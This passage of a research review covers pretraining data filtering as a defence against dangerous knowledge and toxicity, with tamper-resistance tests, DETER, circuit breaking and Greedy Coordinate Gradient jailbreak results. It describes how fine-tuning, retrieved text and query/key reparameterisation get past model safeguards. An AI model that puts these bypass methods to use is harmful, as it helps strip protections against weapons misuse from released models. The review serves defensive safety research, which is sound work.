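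The slower relearning in the main attack is more open to interpretation. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes whether missing knowledge explains it.

### Removing medicine token by token

Deleting whole documents is imprecise. An article about growing lettuce may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a document-level filter has to keep or delete the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the subject most closely related to it.

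To do this, Rathi and Radford needed a classifier that could judge from context whether each token was medical, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They got labelled examples to train it by using another model, whose internal activity researchers had already broken down into thousands of features, each with a rough meaning. They found about 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.

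They tried two ways of using the classifier. In loss masking, medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original.

Rathi and Radford first compared token and document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, making the filters stricter in stages until they removed half of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

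They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew as the models got larger.

The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When answering health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models often wrote nonsense. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

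The 7,000-fold figure shows only how little medicine a model learned during pretraining. Rathi and Radford measured separately how hard the subject is to restore. They compared the filtered models with a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning with RMU. They fine-tuned each one on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method used on a 1.8-billion-parameter model | Tokens needed to restore medical ability, compared with RMU |
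|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as many |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 times as many |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 times as many |

All three kinds of filtering did better than unlearning, but document filtering's advantage was much smaller than the tenfold margin in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that medicine comes up in many kinds of documents, so a document filter misses more of it than it would of a specialised subject. The studies also judged differently when knowledge had been restored, since O'Brien and colleagues asked questions and Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted text.

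*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used a similar test and found that document filtering offered little protection. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. The largest filtered model matched its unfiltered counterpart after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. Token filtering raised this to 230,000 tokens.

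A model probably couldn't learn most of medicine from so little text. Neither model had received special training on medical papers before the attack, so the filtered model may have caught up partly by learning how such papers are written. If so, the test underestimates how long it takes to restore the facts themselves.

Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make relearning much slower. They filtered the training text as before, but after every 50 steps of pretraining they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the deleted documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The method combines shielding with an unusual kind of exposure, because the model is trained on the unwanted text to become worse at predicting it.

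### Does filtering work better in larger models?

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it matters whether the protection grows or shrinks with size. Several studies have found that filtering leaves a larger knowledge gap in bigger models. The evidence on how size affects relearning is less consistent.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, filtered text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language out of the training data for models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. Larger models recovered less of the missing ability, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. This is partly because larger models had more pretraining, so the same attack was proportionally smaller.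 In a separate experiment at 800 million parameters, the same kind of attack mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method.

Rathi and Radford measured the attack as a fraction of pretraining and found a less favourable trend. Larger models needed a smaller fraction to recover the knowledge, whether it had been filtered out or unlearned. But the fraction fell faster for unlearning, so filtering's relative advantage grew with model size.

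The study of protein models found that the total effort needed to restore the removed knowledge rose with model size. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as language models learn from words. Biologists use them to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. The researchers removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data. In models from 35 million to 3 billion parameters, this reduced performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened with size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster.

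The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows the computing power this took, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations), for a group of proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. The figures are ranges because the researchers checked the models only at intervals.

| Model size (parameters) | Computing power needed to recover (exaFLOPs) |
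|---|---|
| 35 million | Less than 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 |

Even at the largest size, recovery would cost only $47 to $79. Part of the increase arises because larger models use more computing power per token. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much as the 650-million-parameter one, which could account for the whole difference in cost between them. The clearest evidence that larger models need more training data is the rise in cost between 150 million and 650 million parameters, which was at least ninefold.

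Performance on some of the more worrying proteins was also easier to restore. At 650 million parameters, performance on most proteins from viruses that infect humans had recovered by the first check, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs of compute. Performance on pathogens of particular concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs to recover, compared with more than 4 for the group in the table.

Harmless training also restored some ability. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, it got better at predicting them in viral proteins too, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia articles had no such effect. The difference may be that the protein training taught a skill that applies to any protein, whereas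 general articles do not help a model recall particular facts about viruses.

### What the tests can show

Even the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* had little dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored 50% on the original version of WMDP-Bio, just above the 46% it would get by always choosing the longest answer. Their stricter versions of the test give a cleaner comparison, but they cannot show how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise gain expert knowledge. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, or learn them from fewer examples.

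The stand-in subjects also differ from the real ones in ways that affect the results. Medicine is a huge subject with millions of public papers, so it is hard to filter completely and easy to teach again. Viral protein sequences are mostly public too. Instructions for making a weapon are rarer, so a developer may have trouble finding enough examples to train a good filter, and an attacker may have trouble finding enough to train on. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the same documents they later used in the attack, which a developer couldn't do without knowing in advance which documents an attacker will have.

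Multiple-choice scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues interfered with the filtered models' internal activity, the models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when they had to judge each answer on its own. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for choosing between options. Measures based on predicting text have a similar problem, since a model can score better by learning the style of writing on a subject.

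Even a correct answer is weak evidence of practical ability. Someone who can recognise the right answer in a list may not be able to carry out a laboratory procedure or work out why it failed, and none of these experiments tested those skills. The experiments also measured the knowledge stored in the models' weights, which matters less if a user can put the missing information in the prompt.

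## Where does filtering fail, and what can be added to it?

Filtering limits the knowledge stored in a model's weights, but it does not stop the model from using a passage that a user pastes in or a search tool retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt contained the relevant text, even though these models had resisted long fine-tuning better than models with any other defence the team tried.

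### Open-book and closed-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with the 1,000 questions on biology abstracts described earlier. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only after reading the abstract. The model sees only the question in the closed-book test, so it needs prior knowledge to score well. The open-book test includes the abstract, so reading comprehension is enough.

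The filtered models kept their reading comprehension because the filter removed only one subject from their training data. Any filter of this kind would probably leave that skill intact. A model that can follow an unfamiliar contract or recipe can probably follow an unfamiliar virology paper too.

The open-book test may overstate the danger. Each abstract contained the answer to its question, whereas someone planning a real attack would have to find the right papers, choose between conflicting methods and notice what the papers leave out. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone who can search for a document can read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers to specialist questions online. They suspect the same is true of models, but know of no direct test in large ones. If they are right, a filtered model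 with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one.

A developer who keeps the weights private could even benefit from a filtered model's ability to use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted researchers.

### What circuit breaking adds

Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful content, protects against some of what filtering misses. It responds to the subject of a text, so it can disrupt the model's use of a passage in the prompt as well as knowledge in its weights. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to their filtered models, the models no longer answered the open-book questions well.

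Combining filtering with circuit breaking also helped against two other attacks. In one, the researchers put 16 biology questions and their correct answers into the prompt before the real question. Filtering alone resisted this less well than circuit breaking alone, but models with both were robust to it. Models with both were also more resistant when the researchers interfered directly with their internal activity.

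None of the defences survived fine-tuning followed by an open-book test, probably because each part of the attack defeats a different defence. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given in the test. In an earlier test, training on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, so an attacker might not need any dangerous text for that step. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has yet found a defence against retrieved information that also survives tampering.

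### What a 33% reduction means

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch at Anthropic with and without a filter that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They report that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance.

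Accuracy was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Because each question had four options, random guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model was therefore 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it, so the filter reduced above-chance accuracy by 33%.

Another way to interpret the scores is to assume that a model knows some answers and guesses blindly at the rest. It would need to know 11.6% of the answers to score 33.7%, and 7.7% to score 30.8%. On this assumption, the filter removed a third of the model's knowledge, but the model had little to begin with. Each score has a margin of error of ±0.4 points. If the errors ran in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

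The same formula gives a larger reduction for *Deep Ignorance*. On its stricter multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 34.7% with the strong filter and to 33.9% with the weak one, reductions of 47% and 51% in accuracy above chance. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differed.

Chen and colleagues also found that it is easy to choose the wrong filter. They tested several ways to recognise harmful documents on text written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what counted as harmful, did best. But when they used it as a second check on real pretraining text, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered text. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, worked better when used alone, and that filter produced the 33% result.

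### What filtering costs

Filtering at the strictness Chen and colleagues chose did not significantly lower scores on any harmless test. They found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the weapons material.

O'Brien and colleagues also found no noticeable loss on high-school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genomics out of that test because those subjects overlap so much with the material they wanted to remove. The result is therefore little evidence of how useful a filtered model would be to a virologist.

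The word list in *Deep Ignorance* suggests the loss could be considerable. Its 6,178 terms include "inactivated vaccine", "herpes simplex virus type 1" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. In a broader test, the word search caught 98% of the documents the researchers wanted to remove, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were among them. The classifier in the weak filter kept some of the wrongly flagged documents from being removed.

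Glarou and Jaggi measured the damage to a neighbouring subject more directly. They filtered medicine out of the training data and measured how much more improbable the correct answers to exam questions became. In their largest model, this error rose on a logarithmic scale by 1.27 for medicine, by about a third as much (0.44) for biology, and by only 0.03 for general subjects.

### Anthropic's later assessment

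Anthropic later decided that filtering was not the right way to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. An employee who works on preventing misuse said publicly that removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but the company expected an effective filter to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. It was unclear whether the reduction in risk would be worth that loss.

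The employee also expected filtering to become brittle as models get better at doing their own research. A model that can search the web, read papers and reason about them needs to remember less. Anthropic had also tried to filter out training data that teaches this kind of research, but did not think this gave enough assurance. It preferred classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content while people use a model. The company can update these when someone finds a new jailbreak, without retraining the model.

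This explanation included no figures. A researcher who had worked on EleutherAI's filtered models replied that outsiders could not tell how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, how much ordinary biology knowledge the models had lost, or whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. He thought these replacements had prevented most of the damage to the models' biology knowledge in EleutherAI's own experiments.

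Other evidence partly supports Anthropic. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to give durable protection when it removes whole fields of science, but not when it removes only narrow topics. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They suggest that results may depend on details of the filter, which developers rarely publish.

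### The case for open-weight models

Anthropic's alternative works only for developers who keep control of their models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifiers. Developers of open-weight models often have to choose between filtering and a safeguard that a short round of fine-tuning removes.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out an approach developed by Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation. It calls filtering "one of the most durable defenses currently available", but it too recommends combining filtering with other defences, because a model can still use dangerous information from a search. Some developers of biology models already filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes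 that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later improved some of the model's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. This result does not show how much protection the filter gave, because nobody knows how much better an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been.

Supporters of filtering also think developers can restore the useful biology it removes. The EleutherAI researcher suggested that a developer could train one filtered model for nearly everyone, then train a copy on the deleted text and offer it to biologists who register. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could restore the missing subject fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive. These expectations partly conflict, because anything that makes the subject easier to restore helps both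 the developer and the attacker. The developer's main advantages are having more computing power and already having the deleted documents.

The case for filtering is weaker when a model's weights stay private, because a monitor that reliably stopped the model from using dangerous text found online would probably also catch it repeating the same information from memory. O'Brien and colleagues reply that monitors will sometimes fail, and that the model's ignorance could then limit the harm.

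### Does slow relearning prove ignorance?

Rosati and colleagues showed that they could change how fast a model learns without changing what it knows. This challenges a different part of the case for filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models learned the unwanted biology more slowly than the unfiltered model, which seemed to show that they lacked the knowledge.

The method uses a redundancy in language models. A model calculates how relevant one token is to another by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If a query is 3 and a key is 4, the result is 12. If someone doubles every query and halves every key, the result is 6 × 2, which is still 12, so the model gives exactly the same answers as before. Mathematicians would call this a change of coordinates, because it describes the same model with different numbers.

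The two versions respond differently to further training. If training adds 0.1 to the key, the original result rises from 12 to 3 × 4.1, or 12.3, while the changed version rises to 6 × 2.1, or 12.6, which is twice the increase. The adjustment itself also doubles, because plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the result. The keys therefore learn four times as fast, and by the same reasoning the queries learn four times as slowly. In general, multiplying the queries by α and dividing the keys by α makes the keys learn α² times as fast and the queries α² times as slowly.

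Rosati and colleagues applied this to the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They then attacked each version by training it on 1,173 of the WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, and tested it on 100 others. They repeated each attack three times with the questions in a different order.

| Model | Queries multiplied by | Steps to reach 60% on training questions (median) | Final score on new questions |
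|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (no change) | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 (no change) | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 54.0% |

The unfiltered model started out faster than the filtered one. Changing its coordinates made it slower without removing any of its knowledge. A different change sped up the filtered model and closed more than half of the gap in final scores. An attacker could make either change in a single pass over the weights, with no extra data or training.

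The experiment by Rosati and colleagues is too small to establish their conclusion that the filtered models' apparent resistance is an artefact of the models' coordinates. Their attack lasted 293 steps and used test questions, while the one in *Deep Ignorance* lasted about 10,000 steps and used scientific papers. Other models could answer nearly a third of the WMDP-Bio questions from the options alone, so some of the improvement may reflect better test-taking. The α² rule also applies only to plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses more elaborate algorithms, which the change would affect differently.

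The theoretical point is better supported. Rosati and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny model that must report whether a number is +1 or −1. The model multiplies the number by a weight, *a*, which starts at 0, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. Its error is ½(*a* − 1)². One training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, after which every answer is correct. The model learned the task in one step because its design already suited the task. A filtered language model trained on plenty of ordinary biology might also learn the missing parts quickly.

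Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and a model that does lack it may still learn it quickly. A fair test would measure how long the attack takes in the fastest coordinates an attacker could easily find. This applies to unlearning too. In one run with a small language model that had unlearned two categories of news, changing the coordinates cut relearning from 280 steps to 25.

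Changing coordinates does not make an unfiltered model safe, because the model still answers questions about dangerous biology and an attacker has no reason to retrain it. The better evidence that filtering kept knowledge out of the *Deep Ignorance* models is that, before the attack, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. A change of coordinates cannot affect that result.

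### Training on false biology

If leaving out true information makes relearning slower, adding false information might make it slower still. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite their collection of threat-related papers in two ways. In the weaker version, it changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways a non-expert would not notice. The anthrax bacterium, for example, became "cone-shaped". In the stronger version, it replaced the content with a jumble of high-school cell biology. The researchers then mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of pretraining.

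This is exposure without a refutation, since the documents were meant to convince the model and contained no warning that they were false.

The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice tests. They did not help against other attacks, and they often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false statements should not teach correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the language of biology, which helped them pick plausible options without gaining any real knowledge.

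They also suspect that the falsehoods were too inconsistent for the model to form beliefs from them. Claude rewrote each paper separately, so one paper might give an invented property of a virus and the next might contradict it. An earlier Anthropic experiment changed a model's beliefs by training it on false documents, which suggests that more carefully planned falsehoods might work. Casper and colleagues warn that methods for changing a model's beliefs often fail to carry over to new situations, and that changing one belief can disturb others.

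O'Brien and colleagues applied a similar approach to a propensity, using two small models from Maini and colleagues. They trained the models to answer harmful requests with plausible but useless instructions, hoping that a successful jailbreak would produce only bad advice. This was also largely ineffective.

### Training in reverse

DETER, Glarou and Jaggi's method, also exposes a filtered model to text on the unwanted subject, but trains it to predict that text badly. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step of gradient ascent, or reversed training, on documents from the most medical 5% of the original training text.

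In ordinary training, the error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is 0.5, the error is 0.69, and if *p* is 0.1, it is 2.30. The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, so an ordinary step moves the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error on ordinary text

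Here η is a small number that controls the size of the step. A reversed step changes the sign:

new weights = old weights + *c*η × gradient of the error on medical text

The model becomes worse at predicting medical text. The constant *c* controls how much worse, and was 5 in most of the models and 3 in the largest.

Reversed steps often damage a finished model's general abilities, because medical text shares its grammar and much of its vocabulary with other text. In DETER, the ordinary steps in between can repair that damage, but they do less to restore the medical knowledge because they contain little medical text. The reversed steps added about 2% to the computing power used for pretraining.

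DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers a model needed to match an unfiltered one, as a multiple of the number needed after document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, the unlearning method from the previous section, to the filtered models after pretraining.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
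|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.5 | 2.2 | 20.4 |

The side effects were modest. In the largest model, DETER raised the error on medical exam answers by 4.09, while document filtering raised it by 1.27. For biology answers, the increases were 0.59 with DETER and 0.44 with document filtering.

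Glarou and Jaggi also tried six other ways to suppress the unwanted text in their smallest model. Several gave the model something specific to predict in place of the real next word, such as a weaker model's predictions. None worked as well as the reversed step, which only makes the real word less likely. False documents also supply a replacement for the truth, which may be partly why they failed, though no experiment has compared the two methods directly.

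Training algorithms use running averages of past gradients to guide the next step, and DETER keeps separate averages for ordinary and reversed steps. When Glarou and Jaggi used the same averages for both in a 113-million-parameter model, its error on medical papers before the attack rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. The model looked as if it had lost far more medical knowledge, but it was no harder to retrain. Its error on biology papers rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57, so sharing the averages did much more damage without adding protection.

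DETER's protection is still small in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model had to train on before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed only about 0.01% as many tokens as it had seen in pretraining. DETER's advantage over token filtering also depends on the measure. On medical exam questions, DETER began well ahead, but the two had converged by the end of the longest attacks.

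The argument about coordinates also applies here, because the 20-fold figure measures relearning speed. Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest learning rate and schedule they could find for each attack, but report no attacks that changed the model's coordinates first. Their results don't show whether the reversed steps removed more medical knowledge or arranged the weights so that the model learns medicine slowly. They also did not test the models with medical text in the prompt, so we don't know whether a model trained to predict such text badly would have trouble using it.

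## Does a model need harmful text in pretraining to recognise and refuse harm?

A filtered model still receives harmful requests, and it has to recognise them to refuse them. A model trained on very few insults may be less likely to write one, but it may also be worse at recognising one. This is the strongest argument for including harmful text in pretraining. Most of the evidence for it concerns the tendency to write toxic text, which means text that is insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful.

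### What toxicity filters take away

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested how removing toxic text from pretraining data affects models of 1.5 billion parameters. They scored web documents with Perspective, a program that rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and deleted every document above a chosen score. After pretraining a model on what remained, they measured how often it continued a prompt with toxic text. They also fine-tuned it on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested how well it could tell new examples apart.

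| Documents removed | Share of text kept | Change in toxic writing | Change in toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

Stricter filtering of the training data made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at detecting toxicity. The model that detected toxicity best was trained on data from which the *least* toxic documents had been removed.

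The loss of detection was fairly small and came mostly from hard cases. On two of the four tests, the strictest filter lowered the score by less than two points. On the hardest test, which was designed to fool classifiers, it lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6. This drop is worrying because people who want to get past a safeguard will look for hard cases.

The amount of text removed is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, which might make a model worse at any task, but a different filter that deleted more than half of the text for being badly written improved detection by 1.8%. The figures for toxic writing call for more caution, because Longpre and colleagues graded the models' output with the same program that chose which documents to delete.

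### Why a rare concept may be hard to steer

Developers rarely release a base model without further training, so Li and colleagues studied what happens when someone tries to make one less toxic. They argue that a model exposed to more toxic text is easier to correct, and they offer a geometric explanation.

Language models seem to represent many concepts, or features, as directions in the space of their internal activity. A developer can steer a model away from toxicity by finding the corresponding direction and pushing the activity the opposite way while the model writes. But a model has more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap, and pushing against one feature also affects any feature whose direction is close to it.

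Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. For a feature *i*, they define it as

E(*i*) = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*

Each *v* has length 1, so the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. The entanglement of toxicity is 0 if every other feature is at right angles to it, and 1 if another feature lies along the same line. The formula ignores the sign because pushing against a feature disturbs a feature pointing the opposite way just as much as one pointing the same way.

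Suppose three features lie in a plane. If they are evenly spaced, the lines through them are 60 degrees apart and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, each feature in the close pair has an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17. In that second arrangement, a push of 10 units against the third feature moves the others by only 1.7 units. The same push against one of the close pair moves its neighbour by 9.4 units, so a developer could hardly suppress one without suppressing the other.

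Some overlap is unavoidable. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*))

or more. For three features in two dimensions this gives 0.5, which is the evenly spaced arrangement. The formula doesn't determine which features end up crowded together, and Li and colleagues suspected that it would be the rare ones.

They tested this with a tiny model whose internal activity had only four dimensions. Its training data came from three generators, each producing sequences of four symbols according to its own rules, which gave 12 features. By the formula, at least one of these features had to have an entanglement of 0.43. They then varied how much data one generator contributed and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When that generator's data was scarce, its features were much more entangled than the others. As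 its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

The tiny model shows that rarity can cause entanglement, but its features were packed very tightly into only four dimensions. A real language model has far more dimensions and an unknown number of features, so the size of the effect could be very different.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. The researchers trained each version twice.

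Entanglement is hard to measure directly because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Li and colleagues instead tested how easily a simple classifier could detect toxicity from the activity of each of the model's attention heads, the components that relate one token to another. Average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text. More heads also had especially high accuracy, which is more useful because steering works through the best heads. This suggests that the model represented toxicity more clearly, but it is indirect evidence for the geometric explanation.

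Without any correction, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan rose from 0% to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10%, then increased again, but remained lower than in the steered model trained only on clean text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, using prompts from two public test sets. ToxiGen contains toxic prompts about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished passages that models tend to complete with toxic text. The last column shows each model's average error in predicting ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model's general abilities.

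| Training data | Correction | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
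| 10% 4chan | Instruction in the prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Strong steering of the 4chan model produced the lowest toxicity, but raised the model's error to 3.23. At that error, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token at random from 25 equally likely ones. The equivalent number for the clean model is 18 under strong steering and 13 without steering. A badly damaged model may write less toxic text simply because its text is less coherent.

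Comparing rows with similar errors is fairer. Under weak steering, the errors are almost the same (2.63 and 2.65), and the 4chan model is less toxic on both tests, by a much wider margin on ToxiGen. Strong steering of the clean model gives about the same error as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.88 and 2.85). In that comparison, the 4chan model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.19 against 19.82, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.28 against 13.33. The benefit of exposure therefore depends on the kind of prompt and on how much error the developer will accept.

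Because steering is an unusual way to make a model safe, Li and colleagues also tried two common kinds of fine-tuning. The 4chan text made little difference with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. Toxicity on ToxiGen was 37.62 for the model with a 10% share of 4chan text and 39.27 for the clean model. The text made a large difference with preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Toxicity fell from 38.86 to 27.45 on ToxiGen and from 29.67 to 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the prediction error barely changed (2.71 and 2.73).

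The result for preference training is the paper's best evidence that exposure to harmful text helps, because developers use this method and damage to the model can't explain the result. The best share of harmful text was again around 10% to 15%.

The 4chan text did not appear to harm general ability either. Models trained on the same number of tokens scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on a broad test of knowledge. However, these are weak models, since guessing would score 25%. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the best share of 4chan text for their own models by experiment.

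C4, the baseline for Li and colleagues' 4chan results, is cleaner than most web text. In the less heavily filtered copy of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, about 5% of the text came from documents that scored above 0.9 for toxicity. A developer who does no toxicity filtering may therefore already be getting some of the benefit that Li and colleagues got from 4chan. This makes their results a better argument against strict toxicity filters than for deliberately adding abusive posts.

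### Does the exposed model resist attack?

Lower toxicity on ordinary prompts does not show that a model is robust. Li and colleagues ran one adversarial test on each model, using Greedy Coordinate Gradient with 200 harmful requests. This method uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of characters that makes a harmful answer more probable when added to the request.

| Training data | Attack success rate without steering | Attack success rate with strong steering |
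|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% |

Exposure alone gave no protection. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 92 requests against the clean model and 77 against the 4chan model, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −2 to 17 points, so chance could account for the difference. Both models faced the same requests, and a comparison request by request might give a narrower interval, but the published totals don't allow one. The calculation also leaves out differences between training runs, which could be as large as the effect.

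Even a real difference would be hard to interpret. Both models were strongly steered, which damages the 4chan model more, and a model that writes worse text will also give fewer usable answers to harmful requests. A better test would compare the two models at equal prediction error, as in the toxicity comparison above.

The steering is also easy to remove, because it adjusts the model only while it runs. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out, and would then have a model that is more toxic than the one trained on clean text. Preference training would be harder to undo because it changes the weights, but Li and colleagues did not report attacks on the models that received it. The case for exposure is therefore much stronger for controlling a model's ordinary behaviour than for resisting an attacker.

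### Teaching a model to refuse a subject it never learned

If models need to understand a subject before they can properly refuse requests about it, filtering out dangerous knowledge should make refusal training less effective. Rathi and Radford tested this on models that their filters had left with very little medical knowledge. The experiment concerns both knowledge and propensity, since it removes medical knowledge and then tries to teach the models to refuse.

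They started with 1.8-billion-parameter models that had already learned to chat. They fine-tuned each one to refuse health questions like those people type into search engines, but to follow ordinary instructions on other subjects. Then they gave it new examples of both and had another language model count the refusals. They repeated the training three times for each model.

The result depended on how the pretraining data was filtered. Removing medical tokens produced a model that refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary instructions. The model trained with loss masking, which leaves those tokens visible, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions, so it had hardly learned to tell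 them apart.

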